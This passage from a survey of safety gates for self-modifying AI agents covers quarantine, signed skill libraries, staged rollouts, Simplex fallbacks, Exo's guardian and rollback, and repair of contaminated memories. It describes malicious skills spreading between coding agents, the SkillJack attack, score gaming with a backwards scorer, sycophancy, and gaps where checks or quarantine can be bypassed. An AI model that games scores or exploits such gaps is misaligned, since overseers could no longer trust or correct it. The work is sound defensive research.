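Wang and colleagues defend separate protection for teachability against the objection that an agent that continues to receive updates might seem to remain correctable by definition. They reply that an update can run as planned and still have no effect beyond the corrected case. They also cite research showing that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn during long training, even without self-modification. To the objection that reserving capacity for future corrections makes a system perform worse, they accept the loss in performance and compare it to the distance a driver keeps for braking.

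An operator can test for the problem without accepting the whole theory. Wang and colleagues suggest giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. A gate could give the same corrections to copies of the current and proposed versions, then compare how they handle related cases that the corrections did not mention. For the email agent, the user would tell both copies to keep one complaint, then check what they do with twenty others. If the current version keeps eighteen and the proposed one keeps three, the change has made the agent harder to correct, even if both versions sort the rest of the mail equally well.

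## Quarantine, review and release

Some changes pass most of their tests but raise doubts that the gate's checks can't resolve. One step may look risky, the gain may be suspiciously large, or nobody may know where the change came from. Accepting such a change puts the live system at risk, but rejecting it may waste useful work. Several systems therefore hold the change back, or limit its use, until more evidence is available.

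### Four states of a change

Published systems use different names, but most of their designs fit into four states:

| State | What may read or run the change | What moves it onward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The gate, reviewers and test copies of the agent | A pass, a failure or an unresolved doubt |
| Quarantined | Reviewers and test copies; the live agent not at all, or with reduced influence | New evidence, a repair or a person's decision |
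| Active | The live agent | Harm, disuse or a better version |
| Retired | Reviewers, for records and rollback | Usually nothing, though a person may restore it |

Suppose the email agent drafts a version of morning-catchup for a team's shared mailbox. The draft passes its tests, but one step forwards attachments to an address the user doesn't recognise. While the draft is in quarantine, the user can read it, ask colleagues about the address and run it on a copy of the mailbox, but the agent can't use it on real mail.

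*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this separation in Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that turns records of an agent's successful tasks into skills. A new skill is a "candidate", and the agent's search can't return it until it is admitted. The search also leaves out retired skills and any active skill that newer evidence contradicts, until the conflict is resolved.

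Other systems let the live agent use a new skill while they are still judging it. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) puts new skills on probation and estimates their reliability with a simple formula:

```
reliability = (passes + 1) / (trials + 2)
```

A skill without any trials starts with a reliability of 0.5. Three successes in three trials raise it to 0.8 instead of 1, so a short lucky run counts for less. The skill becomes active after enough trials if its reliability is above a threshold. Repeated failures or a user's explicit rejection send it to an archive.

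*SkillForge* (2026) is more lenient. A trial skill becomes active once the agent has used it a set number of times, regardless of how well the skill performed, and only an active skill can be retired for a low score. This protects new skills from an unlucky start, but it also keeps bad ones in use for longer.

These trial periods provide evidence of how the skill performs in real work, which a strict quarantine can't. They suit changes whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. The mailbox draft is a poor candidate because a single run could send confidential attachments to a stranger.

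A skill may be retired because it did harm or because the model no longer needs it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TrackRL, which manages skills while a model is in training. TrackRL removed one skill after its measured usefulness fell to -0.11, with the whole confidence interval below zero. It retired another because the model had mastered the task and the skill added nothing. An operator should record the reason for each retirement, because only a harmful skill gives a reason to search for damaged descendants.

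### How SafeEvolve edits and retires skills

SafeEvolve, which Mao and colleagues published in August 2026 with their study of unsafe skills, works alongside an agent's existing learning method in six steps:

1. **Score the risk.** A language model called the critic reads the new skill with its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
2. **Cut the text.** A second model prompt, the deleter, removes the marked passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, even a safety check.
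3. **Check again.** The critic scores the edited skill. The edit replaces the original only if the skill still loads and its risk has fallen. SafeEvolve makes at most two attempts.
4. **Store the skill.** If no edit succeeds, the original enters the library with its risk score attached.
5. **Count harmful outcomes.** When a task ends in harm, every skill that the agent retrieved for it receives a mark.
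6. **Retire the skill.** Two marks are enough, as is a risk score of at least 0.6. A skill also retires if its estimated usefulness is below 0.35 after two observations.

The critic might give the mailbox draft a risk score of 0.7 and mark the forwarding step. The deleter would remove that step and keep the sorting and archiving instructions. If the shorter skill then scored 0.2, it would enter the library.

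The critic can't reject a skill as it is written. But SafeEvolve runs its retirement rules after each batch of updates, so a skill that still scores 0.6 or more should be retired before the next tasks begin. A skill that the critic scores at 0.5 stays in use until it has caused harm twice and the harm has been detected both times.

A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more of the useful work. The deleter must keep the skill's structure and its harmless steps. The system then replays a small set of harmless tasks with the edited skill and accepts the edit only if the agent's performance stays above a threshold. If the edit fails, the original skill can go into "soft quarantine", a reversible hold. Penalties for risky use also become gradual. The first risky use lowers a skill's rank in searches, repeated risky use puts it in soft quarantine, and repeated harm or a confident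 finding of high risk retires it.

### What SafeEvolve prevented and what it cost

Mao and colleagues tested both versions on OpenClaw with two learning methods. The table shows the results for the 150 harmless tasks in new sessions.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
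| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful outcomes from 32 to 6, but the share of legitimate work the agent completed also fell by 12.7 percentage points. With SafeEvolve-UP, there were 8 harmful outcomes and that share fell by only 1.3 points. During the earlier learning tasks, the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with SafeEvolve (58.0%) than without protection (58.4%).

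SafeEvolve compares less well with SecureClaw, a set of rule-based checks for OpenClaw. SecureClaw allowed 7 harmful outcomes, one more than SafeEvolve, but the agent completed far more work. SecureClaw also did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is that agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 13 tasks, compared with 37 under SecureClaw. That could matter in later tasks, where a retrieved skill might cause harm that didn't occur in these tests.

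The "usefulness only" row shows results for a control that could downrank or retire skills but couldn't edit them and had no information about safety. It achieved about three-quarters of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm and increased the amount of work completed. On these tasks, removing unhelpful skills was itself a substantial safety measure.

Retiring skills for safety reasons seems to explain most of the drop in legitimate work completed under SafeEvolve. When Mao and colleagues switched off this kind of retirement, the agent completed 60.7% of the legitimate work and harmful outcomes rose only from 6 to 8, but unsafe retrieval doubled. One likely reason for the drop is that SafeEvolve marks every retrieved skill when a task goes wrong, so it can retire a useful skill because of another skill's fault.

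SafeEvolve was much less effective against openly malicious requests. During learning, agents using it still carried out 66.0% of them, compared with 70.4% without protection. The method mainly limits what the agent carries forward from such a task.

### What a skill in soft quarantine can still do

The published algorithm for SafeEvolve-UP does not stop the agent from using a quarantined skill. After a failed repair, it marks the original skill as quarantined and then adds it to the library for the next tasks. The retrieval step ranks skills by usefulness and risk but does not exclude quarantined ones. If implemented as written, the algorithm lets the agent find the skill and run its unsafe step, although a high risk score makes this less likely.

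Soft quarantine comes after a lower search rank and before retirement in the order of penalties, which suggests that it restricts a skill more than a lower rank does. But the algorithm doesn't define that restriction, and it has no step that releases a skill from quarantine. An operator who adopts the design has to decide what quarantine restricts and how a skill is released.

OpenClaw's own quarantine is clearer on this point, because nobody can apply a quarantined draft directly. However, it covers only drafts, while soft quarantine can also cover a skill the agent has been using for weeks. Tasks that depend on such a skill may fail if it suddenly disappears, which is a reason to reduce its influence gradually when the suspected harm is minor. If the skill may be leaking passwords, the operator should block it completely and accept the failed tasks.

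### Gains that are too large to believe

If a change to its own prompts, tools or skills raises the score by more than 0.3, the Infinity Machine holds the change for human review instead of activating it. This is sensible because such an unusually large gain may come from the score gaming described earlier.

There is no sign yet that the rule has been useful, and it can't take effect with the present test tasks. The current version scores 0.927 on the seen tasks and 1.000 on the hidden ones, so the largest possible gain is 0.073, which is too small to trigger the rule. An operator could instead quarantine any change that closes most of the remaining gap to a perfect score. A gain of 0.05 would then need an explanation.

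A large gain can also be real. Hyperagents improved sharply at paper review, partly by learning the required answer format. A reviewer could confirm this quickly by reading a few answers.

This rule would let small false gains through. The invalid quantum code described earlier scored only slightly higher than the genuine one. The rule doesn't apply to research solutions, but a similar one would probably have missed the invalid code.

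### Skills without a trusted signature

An agent can inadvertently write a harmful skill. *EVOMAL* tested coding agents that consult a shared skill library before writing new skills. After the researchers planted a few malicious skills in the library, the agents copied the malicious code into their own skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of the relevant tasks, depending on the model. Deleting the planted skills did not always help, because the agents' copies remained in the library. Three of the six models stayed infected, and one was still writing malicious skills in 68% of tasks after five rounds.

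*EVOMAL* models the spread like an epidemic:

```
new copies per infected skill = c × q × φ
```

Here c is the chance that an agent copies the code when it sees the skill, q is the number of later tasks that retrieve the skill, and φ is the share of copies that stay in the library. The formula overestimated the growth per round in the experiments about tenfold, so it is unsuitable for forecasts. But it does show why blocking retrieval works for any model, since an infected skill has no copies if q is zero.

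The paper therefore proposes a signed quarantine. Skills that an agent writes go into a separate store that its search can't reach. A trusted curator can place a skill in the searchable library by adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. *EVOMAL* proves that an agent's own infected skills then have a negligible chance of reaching later tasks, provided that several conditions hold:

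- The search returns only skills that have a valid signature and appear in the curator's log.
- The agent can't obtain the secret key or get the curator to sign its skills.
- Skills that the agent writes stay in quarantine for the whole period.
- No other route, such as a memory summary, an error message or old conversation history, shows a quarantined skill to the model.

The proof also assumes that a first malicious skill gets in. An attacker who keeps getting new skills past the curator can therefore still cause new infections, although these no longer multiply.

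The condition that skills stay in quarantine is hard to accept in practice, because an agent that can never use its own skills can't improve through them. If the curator releases some, safety depends on the curator's error rate, which *EVOMAL* doesn't analyze. The condition about other routes is easy to break by accident. If the email agent writes a summary of a quarantined skill into its memory, the instructions can reach the next task without a signature.

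A signature shows who approved a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but a curator can sign a harmful skill, and signing it doesn't fix it. The gate does not find infected skills that are already signed, and it can't undo what a skill did when it ran.

In Zep Agent Skills, each skill cites the task records that support it. If a person deletes one of those records, the service immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable, then schedules a repair. Copies that an agent made elsewhere may have no recorded citations, and this process does not cover copies without them.

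### Automatic release and human review

Automatic release is fast and applies the same standard every time. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' filings with the US financial regulator. It releases a new skill without human approval, but only if accuracy improves on the type of question the skill was written for, no protected question changes from right to wrong, and the skill never activates on a set of questions outside its scope. These conditions are strict, but they test the skill only on questions that someone thought to include.

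Zep Agent Skills also releases skills automatically by default. Chalef and colleagues chose this so that a new procedure can help on the next run without waiting for a reviewer. An organisation can switch to manual approval, or require it only for skills that use certain tools. The approval must then come from an authenticated person, so an agent with a software key can't approve its own skill.

The service compensates for automatic release by giving new skills lower trust scores. A skill's score is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate, counting only outcomes that an independent party has verified. Five successes in five trials give a score of 0.57, and 20 in 20 give 0.84. A separate search weight falls when a skill fails. However, a skill based on a single successful task can still be active. The main experiments used only automatic release, so they don't show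 whether reviewers would have stopped more bad skills.

The Infinity Machine shows how automatic approval can go wrong. Normally, a person must approve a scorer written by an agent before it can be used. In autonomous mode, machine checks replace the person, and they approved the sorting-network task whose score was backwards. A human reviewer might have noticed the mistake, but this is far from certain, since Ganesan had made the same one by hand.

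A system can reasonably release changes automatically when errors are easy to detect and reverse, and ask a person first when a change can send messages, spend money or delete data. For the mailbox draft, new wording in a reply template could go live after automatic tests, while the forwarding step would wait for the user's approval.

### Rules agreed in advance

Review can also happen before a change exists. The developer and the reviewer agree which kinds of change are allowed, how to test them and what results they must achieve. Later changes that follow the agreement need no separate approval.

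US law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The agency's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

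- **A description of the modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and sets the results that a change must reach.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The law is in force, while the guidance is advice that manufacturers don't have to follow exactly. For example, a hypothetical company could plan to retrain software that detects bleeding in brain scans whenever hospitals introduce a new scanner. The plan might require the updated software to detect bleeding at least as often as the current version on a fresh set of scans, with no increase in false alarms. The company could release an update that met both conditions, but the plan would not cover software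 that also began to detect tumours.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

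The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems start later. The original dates were August 2026 for most listed uses, such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the exception does not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

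The two rules also differ in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews a US plan before authorising it. Under the EU Act, an outside body assesses many medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems do the assessment themselves.

An operator can use the same approach for an ordinary agent. The user of morning-catchup could let the agent update its list of newsletter senders whenever it sorts 60 test messages without an error, and require approval for any other change. Such a plan works well for routine updates that someone can describe beforehand, but less well for open-ended self-modification, because some useful changes are unexpected. For example, nobody had planned the editing tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine built for itself, so a narrow plan would have sent it to a reviewer.

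### The costs of waiting and the limits of triggers

Quarantine delays the benefit of a good change. If a task comes up daily and review takes five working days, the agent repeats the task five times without the new skill. The delay can also be dangerous when the change is a repair. SafeEvolve avoids some of this delay by letting edits that only remove or narrow instructions take effect as soon as the critic has checked them.

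Human review becomes difficult at scale. Zep Agent Skills produced 275 active skills from one benchmark of 625 office tasks. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a person about 46 hours, not counting the candidates that never became active.

Sending only suspicious skills to a human reviewer may still leave too many to check carefully. An audit cited in *EVOMAL* found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces, or about 1.6 in 1,000. In the paper's own tests, a classifier that caught the planted skills also flagged 47% of the harmless ones. If both rates applied to the same library, a reviewer would have to check about 470 skills in every 1,000 to find one or two malicious ones. After hundreds of false alarms, the reviewer might well start approving skills too quickly.

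Some harmful changes never trigger a review. Chen and colleagues warn that an unsafe update can lie dormant until a later task activates it, so a period without visible harm doesn't show that the stored state is safe. SafeEvolve can't give a mark for harm to a skill that the agent never retrieves, so only the critic's reading of the skill's text could expose it.

Removing unused skills helps with some of these cases. Zep Agent Skills can retire a new skill that agents don't use, which also removes any hidden fault in it. But the same rule would remove a sound procedure for closing the annual accounts if nobody needed it for eleven months.

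SafeEvolve retires a skill after two harmful outcomes, so a skill that does harm only in a rare situation can stay active for a long time, even if the agent uses it every day. Suppose morning-catchup runs once each morning and mishandles one kind of message that appears in one run out of 200. Two harmful outcomes would take 400 days on average, so the skill would stay active for more than a year, even if someone noticed the harm both times.

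## Monitoring an active change and undoing it

Tests and review can't find every fault, and a rare fault may appear only after hundreds of real tasks. Many operators therefore activate a change in stages, so that an early fault affects little work and the old version is ready to be restored.

### Staged activation

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides the adoption of an update into four states. The update starts as a candidate, a frozen proposal, and becomes "audit-passed" when it meets the statistical and governance requirements. It then enters a canary, a trial on a limited amount of real work. It becomes "committed", the agent's lasting configuration, only if it meets criteria the operator set before the canary began. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also recommends a shadow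 evaluation, in which the new version receives the same inputs as the old one but its outputs have no effect.

For a company's customer support agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the new version does | What the operator measures | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts answers that nobody receives | Crashes, retries, disagreements with the old version | A draft that breaks a rule the old version followed |
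| Canary | Answers 5% of requests | Errors, delays, complaints, refunds granted | An error rate above a preset limit, or any leak of private data |
| Wider use | Answers 25%, then 50% | The same, for each type of customer and task | A clear decline in any group |
| Full use | Answers everything | A fixed set of safety tests, repeated regularly | A changed decision that a reviewer considers worse |

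The shadow stage can reveal faults that a sandbox misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that in experiments with agents that control robots, shadow runs revealed an average of 8 additional cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy. Sandbox tests found none of the retry problems, which appeared only under live timing.

A shadow version's actions are never carried out, so their consequences can't be observed. Suppose the old support agent offers a refund where the new one would have asked for an order number. The customer replies to the refund offer, so the rest of the conversation provides little evidence of how the new version would have handled the case.

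*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a changed prompt in a canary release with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. The operator watches delays, error rates and user feedback, and rolls the prompt back at once if the agent breaks more of its constraints or users become less satisfied.

Whether two days are enough depends on the traffic. At 10,000 requests a day, a 5% canary handles 1,000 requests in 48 hours. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in that time. If the ordinary error rate rises from 2% to 3%, a standard significance test would detect the rise less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,400 canary requests.

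Testing a new version of one person's email agent on 5% of the traffic is nearly useless, since 5% of 40 messages a day is two messages. It makes more sense to limit what the new version may do, for example by letting it draft replies but not send them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* allows a canary to restrict permissions as well as traffic, and describes a simple traffic split as sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises.

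Each stage also has to last long enough for faults to become visible. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users within about a day, before the problem was clear.

A canary needs a stop condition and someone with the authority to act on it. In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, an alert reached staff two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the run continued. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends recording the exact old and new versions, the start and end times, the amount of work, the measurements, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. The new version must not modify itself during the canary, because the operator would then be monitoring a version that had never passed the tests. If it does change, the changed version counts as a new candidate.

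*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a staged rollout in a working product. The system usually looks for better prompts and search settings once a week. LinkedIn tried new ways of handling requests in new workflows with little traffic before extending them to established ones. When bad data got into a search index that would take hours to rebuild, the system sent the affected questions to a pool of known safe content instead, which cut recovery time to minutes.

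### Watching for later decline

Monitoring software has to distinguish a real decline from the normal ups and downs of a long task. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a monitor that compares each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the agent's best score so far. The monitor raises a warning if the score falls more than 0.15 below the best, or if ten steps bring no gain of at least 0.02 while the best is still under 0.5. An agent that starts badly but keeps improving therefore triggers no warning.

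After a confirmed failure, the agent writes itself a new rule, which takes effect provisionally. The harness then replays up to three earlier failures and two cases that used to work. In the experiments, this replay rejected 383 proposed rules. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse, so checking only that failure would have missed the damage.

When no earlier case is available for replay, the harness monitors the next three sessions instead, which provides much weaker evidence. If there is no record of how often the failure used to occur, the harness uses a baseline of 100%, so a single session without the failure counts as an improvement. If the failure really occurs in 30% of sessions, a new rule that does nothing would still pass 97% of the time.

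Rules that pass individually can also conflict with each other, so the harness replays all its stored cases with every active rule enabled. It reports a failure if any score has dropped by 0.05 or more, even if other scores have risen. This check detects only the kinds of decline that the stored cases test for.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar check for safety, which they call boundary drift. The operator asks the original agent and the current one a fixed set of questions about what they would refuse, confirm or do. If 6 of 40 decisions differ, the drift is 15%. The number doesn't show whether the agent has become safer or less safe, so someone has to read the six that differ.

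### The Simplex architecture

Staging limits how many tasks a faulty version handles, but in a factory or an aircraft a single bad command may do unacceptable harm. Control engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production.

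Redundant computers that vote on each command don't help with upgrades. If a minority of the computers receive the new software, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If a majority receive it and it contains a bug, the system fails.

The Simplex architecture pairs the experimental controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. The experimental controller runs the machine as long as the trusted one could still recover from the result. If a command would break this condition, the system refuses it and the trusted controller takes over. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains that the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that the experimental controller is correct.

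Take a machine whose condition is a single number x, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. At each step, a controller chooses a push u between −1 and 1:

```
x(t+1) = 1.5 × x(t) + u
```

Without a push, any tilt grows by half at every step. At x = 2, the strongest correction gives 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, so the controller can hold the pole in place but can't bring it closer to upright. At x = 2.1, the strongest correction gives 2.15, then 2.225, so no correction can stop the pole from falling. The same holds on the other side, so the recoverable region runs from −2 to 2.

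| Current x | Trial push u | Next x | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.90 | Allow |
| 1.0 | +0.8 | 2.30 | Refuse |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 1.95 | Allow |
| 1.9 | −0.6 | 2.25 | Refuse |

The last push is in the right direction but too weak. The system blocks it and lets the trusted controller push with −1 instead, which moves x to 1.85. The trusted controller can then bring the pole upright in seven more steps. The system has to check each push before applying it, because switching to the trusted controller no longer helps once x has passed 2.

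Real machines also face disturbances. If a gust can add or subtract up to 0.1 at each step, the trusted controller can guarantee recovery only between −1.8 and 1.8. Engineers may also be unable to prove that recovery is possible throughout the full region. If they can prove it only between −1.5 and 1.5, the largest push the system would allow at x = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0, although some stronger pushes would be safe.

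*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) addresses this loss of freedom in mobile robots. Its system has several trusted controllers, calculates safe regions while the robot is running, and switches between the controllers to give the experimental controller more room. The system kept the robot safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

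Simplex also used a form of shadow stage when engineers replaced a component. The new component received live data and calculated its output, which the system checked but did not use. The system switched to the new component only after this output had settled. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues let audience members insert bugs into software that was balancing a pendulum. They report that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

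Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example from aviation. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its backup is based on the control rules of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

### Why a language agent has no simple recoverable region

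No one has an equation, like the one for the pole, that predicts how an email agent's actions will change its situation. That situation includes the mailbox, the agent's memory and what people believe after reading its messages. No trusted controller can recover from every possible result.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, draws the same contrast. Safety controllers usually enforce limits that engineers can state formally, while a check for whether an agent has misunderstood something offers only probabilistic assurance. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent judge but explicitly does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

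For systems with separate states, Sha and colleagues define the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and damage. A childproof cap adds one such state, since a person has to push it down before opening the bottle. Permanently deleting an email has no margin, but a trash folder that keeps messages for 30 days adds one. An outbox that waits ten minutes before sending adds a margin to sending email.

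An operator can also set exact limits on anything countable. For example, if an agent books travel from a fixed budget, software outside the agent can refuse any purchase that would leave too little money to cancel all its current bookings. This protects the budget even if the agent's reasons for the purchase are wrong, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending the hotel a rude message.

### Exo, an agent that replaces its own running code

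*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that edits its harness in the middle of a task. The system has an executor, which the agent may rewrite, and a protected layer, which it may not. The executor contains the tools, prompts, model calls, memory handling and the rules for when to attempt an improvement. It starts with about 1,000 lines of code, while the protected layer has about 20,000.

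A replacement takes four steps:

1. The agent edits the executor's source files, which are in its sandbox, and can test the edits with its normal tools.
2. It asks for a replacement.
3. The guardian, a program in the protected layer, builds the new version and checks it.
4. If the check succeeds, the guardian activates the new version, which continues the same task. Otherwise, the old version stays active.

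By default, the guardian checks only that the build succeeds, meaning that the source files turn into a program that can run, so an executor that sends every email twice could pass. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build doesn't guarantee that the program works correctly or has improved. They suggest adding review by a language model, trials in a copied environment or human approval, but leave these to future work.

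The guardian also can't rescue a new version that builds correctly and then freezes. Something outside the executor must have the authority to stop it and start a fallback. All the protections depend on keeping the storage and replacement rules out of the agent's reach, and one development configuration doesn't enforce this.

Exo can roll back three things separately:

| What goes back | How | What stays or is missing |
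|---|---|---|
| Code | The guardian reactivates an earlier executor | The history and sandbox stay as they are |
| History and memory | The agent continues from an earlier event or retrieves an older version of a saved file | The original record remains |
| Environment | The system restores a snapshot of the sandbox | Docker snapshots leave out the memory of running programs and files stored on the host |

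This separation lets an operator remove a bad edit without losing a day's work. Exo also never deletes the history, so the agent can still see what it tried and why it failed. One risk is that the restored code may not be compatible with the saved memory, for example if the newer code saved it in a format that the older code can't read.

### What the Exo experiments measured

Krentsel and colleagues used three sets of graded tasks to compare Exo with an agent that started out the same but could not edit its harness. The first three rows of the table show results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

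| Tasks | Result without editing | Result with editing | Cost without editing | Cost with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, new tasks after a learning period | 96.9% passed | 96.9% passed | $0.359 per task | $0.141 per task |
| SREGym, diagnosing faults in running services | 81 seconds (median) | 53 seconds (median) | $0.892 per incident | $0.584 per incident |
| Continual Learning Bench, fixing software issues | All resolved | All resolved | $0.507 per issue | $0.436 per issue |
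| AppWorld with the weaker GPT-5 mini | 55% passed | 59% passed | $6.73 in total | $6.63 in total |

The savings on AppWorld covered the cost of learning, since total spending fell from $57.36 to $32.70. The weaker model made few edits and did not reuse the tools it had built, so self-modification helped it little.

The researchers also ran Exo in an emulated version of the online game RuneScape, alongside two other agent harnesses, Codex and Pi. On a long combat task, Exo cost $3.71, Codex $7.26 and Pi $7.95. Exo was the most expensive for the first 25 minutes because it was building tools, including one that carried out a series of attacks without the model having to decide on each one. When the agents repeated the task on new accounts, Exo's cost fell to $1.92. Each figure comes from a single run.

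Exo did worse on quests, where each task is different and a tool rarely saves more than it costs to build. Over three runs, it averaged $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi.

These experiments measured cost, speed and completed work. Krentsel and colleagues did not insert faulty edits to measure how many the guardian stopped or how often a rollback restored a working agent. The results show that an agent can keep working while it rewrites its harness, but they provide little evidence that the protections work when an edit goes wrong.

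*Governed Capability Evolution* measured how often rollback succeeded. When sensor noise disturbed the system, an average of 78.3% of rollbacks succeeded over five runs of 12 attempts each. The rate varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Operators should therefore rehearse returning to an old version before relying on rollback.

### What rollback cannot undo

Even a perfect rollback restores only the system itself. Krentsel and colleagues note that neither Exo's code rollback nor its sandbox rollback reverses effects outside Exo.

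| Effect | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A message sent | Send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
| Money spent | Cancel the order or ask for a refund | Fees and purchases that nobody will take back |
| Data disclosed | Replace passwords and warn the people affected | Copies of private information |
| A robot's movement | Repair the damage | Injury and wear |
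| A decision about a patient | Review the case | A missed chance for treatment |

Wei and colleagues give the last two examples, and recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed where a robot's software can't change them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's gripper wears and its calibration drifts during trials, so the robot may behave differently than before even after its old software is restored.

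*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends that agents with powerful tools have procedures for compensating actions, such as the corrections and refunds in the table. The operator should write these procedures before activation, because an agent that has just caused a problem may be poorly suited to improvising the remedy.

Rollback can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the operator then restores the agent's memory from a backup made before the payment. The restored memory has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. A history that survives rollback, like Exo's, helps if the agent checks it before acting.

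The problem is harder when a connection fails during a payment and nobody knows whether the payment went through. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, which keeps the original authorisation reserved until the outcome is known. It allows a new attempt only after confirming that the first request had no effect and can no longer arrive. Its developers saw no duplicates in 80 tests with commercial payment and email services, which covered cancellations, simultaneous requests and crashes.

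### One bad memory and its descendants

Rollback also misses descendants that have left the part of the system it restores. In an invented example, a user tells the email agent not to answer Hartley, a supplier, for a week because the two are about to meet in person. The agent saves the instruction without the time limit.

| Week | Where it is stored | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's memory | Messages from Hartley need no reply |
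| 2 | A summary of recent memories | Messages from suppliers need no reply |
| 3 | The skill morning-catchup | Archive all messages from suppliers |
| 4 | A colleague's agent, which has copied the skill | Archive all messages from suppliers |

In week 4, the colleague's agent archives a warning from a different supplier about a late delivery. The user finds the original memory and deletes it, but the summary and both copies of the skill still work. Restoring the user's agent to its state before week 1 would remove the summary and that agent's copy of the skill, but it would also erase three weeks of useful learning and leave the colleague's agent unchanged.

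Chen and colleagues describe SkillJack, an attack in which harmful records of past work become skills. After they deleted the source records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. In one system, safety checks detected 98.5% of the harmful records but only 11.4% of the skills derived from them.

### The order of a repair

Chen and colleagues advise quarantining the affected material and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the copies. For the Hartley memory, a repair would have four steps:

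1. **Freeze.** The operators of both agents block the memory, the summary and the skill, but keep copies. They also pause learning so that no new descendants appear during the repair.

2. **Record the lineage.** They use logs to find everything that drew on the memory, then everything that drew on those items. Wei and colleagues include caches in this search, as well as other users of the same procedure. A text search for "Hartley" would find only the first item, because the later ones mention suppliers in general.

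3. **Remove.** They delete the false rule or restore its missing limit, and rebuild the summary from sound memories. They also look through the archived mail for suppliers who are still waiting for an answer.

4. **Test for return.** They give both agents new messages from suppliers, in sessions that contain none of the old conversation. Then they let learning resume and repeat the test after the next summary.

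Operators can easily lose track of the lineage. If they have a 90% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, they have only a 73% chance of following all three links from the original memory to the colleague's agent. Chen and colleagues therefore want a recovery report to list what the operators repaired and tested, what they could not inspect and what remains uncertain. They also recommend giving users a way to reopen a case if the behaviour comes back.

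The rule could come back even if no copy of it survives. The mailbox now holds weeks of unanswered, archived messages from suppliers, and an agent that learns from past behaviour might infer the same rule again. Habits can also persist after the conditions that produced them are corrected. In the contaminated agents described earlier, insecure habits mostly survived further evolution on clean tests. A test on the day of the repair can't rule out either problem.

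### How little research tests recovery

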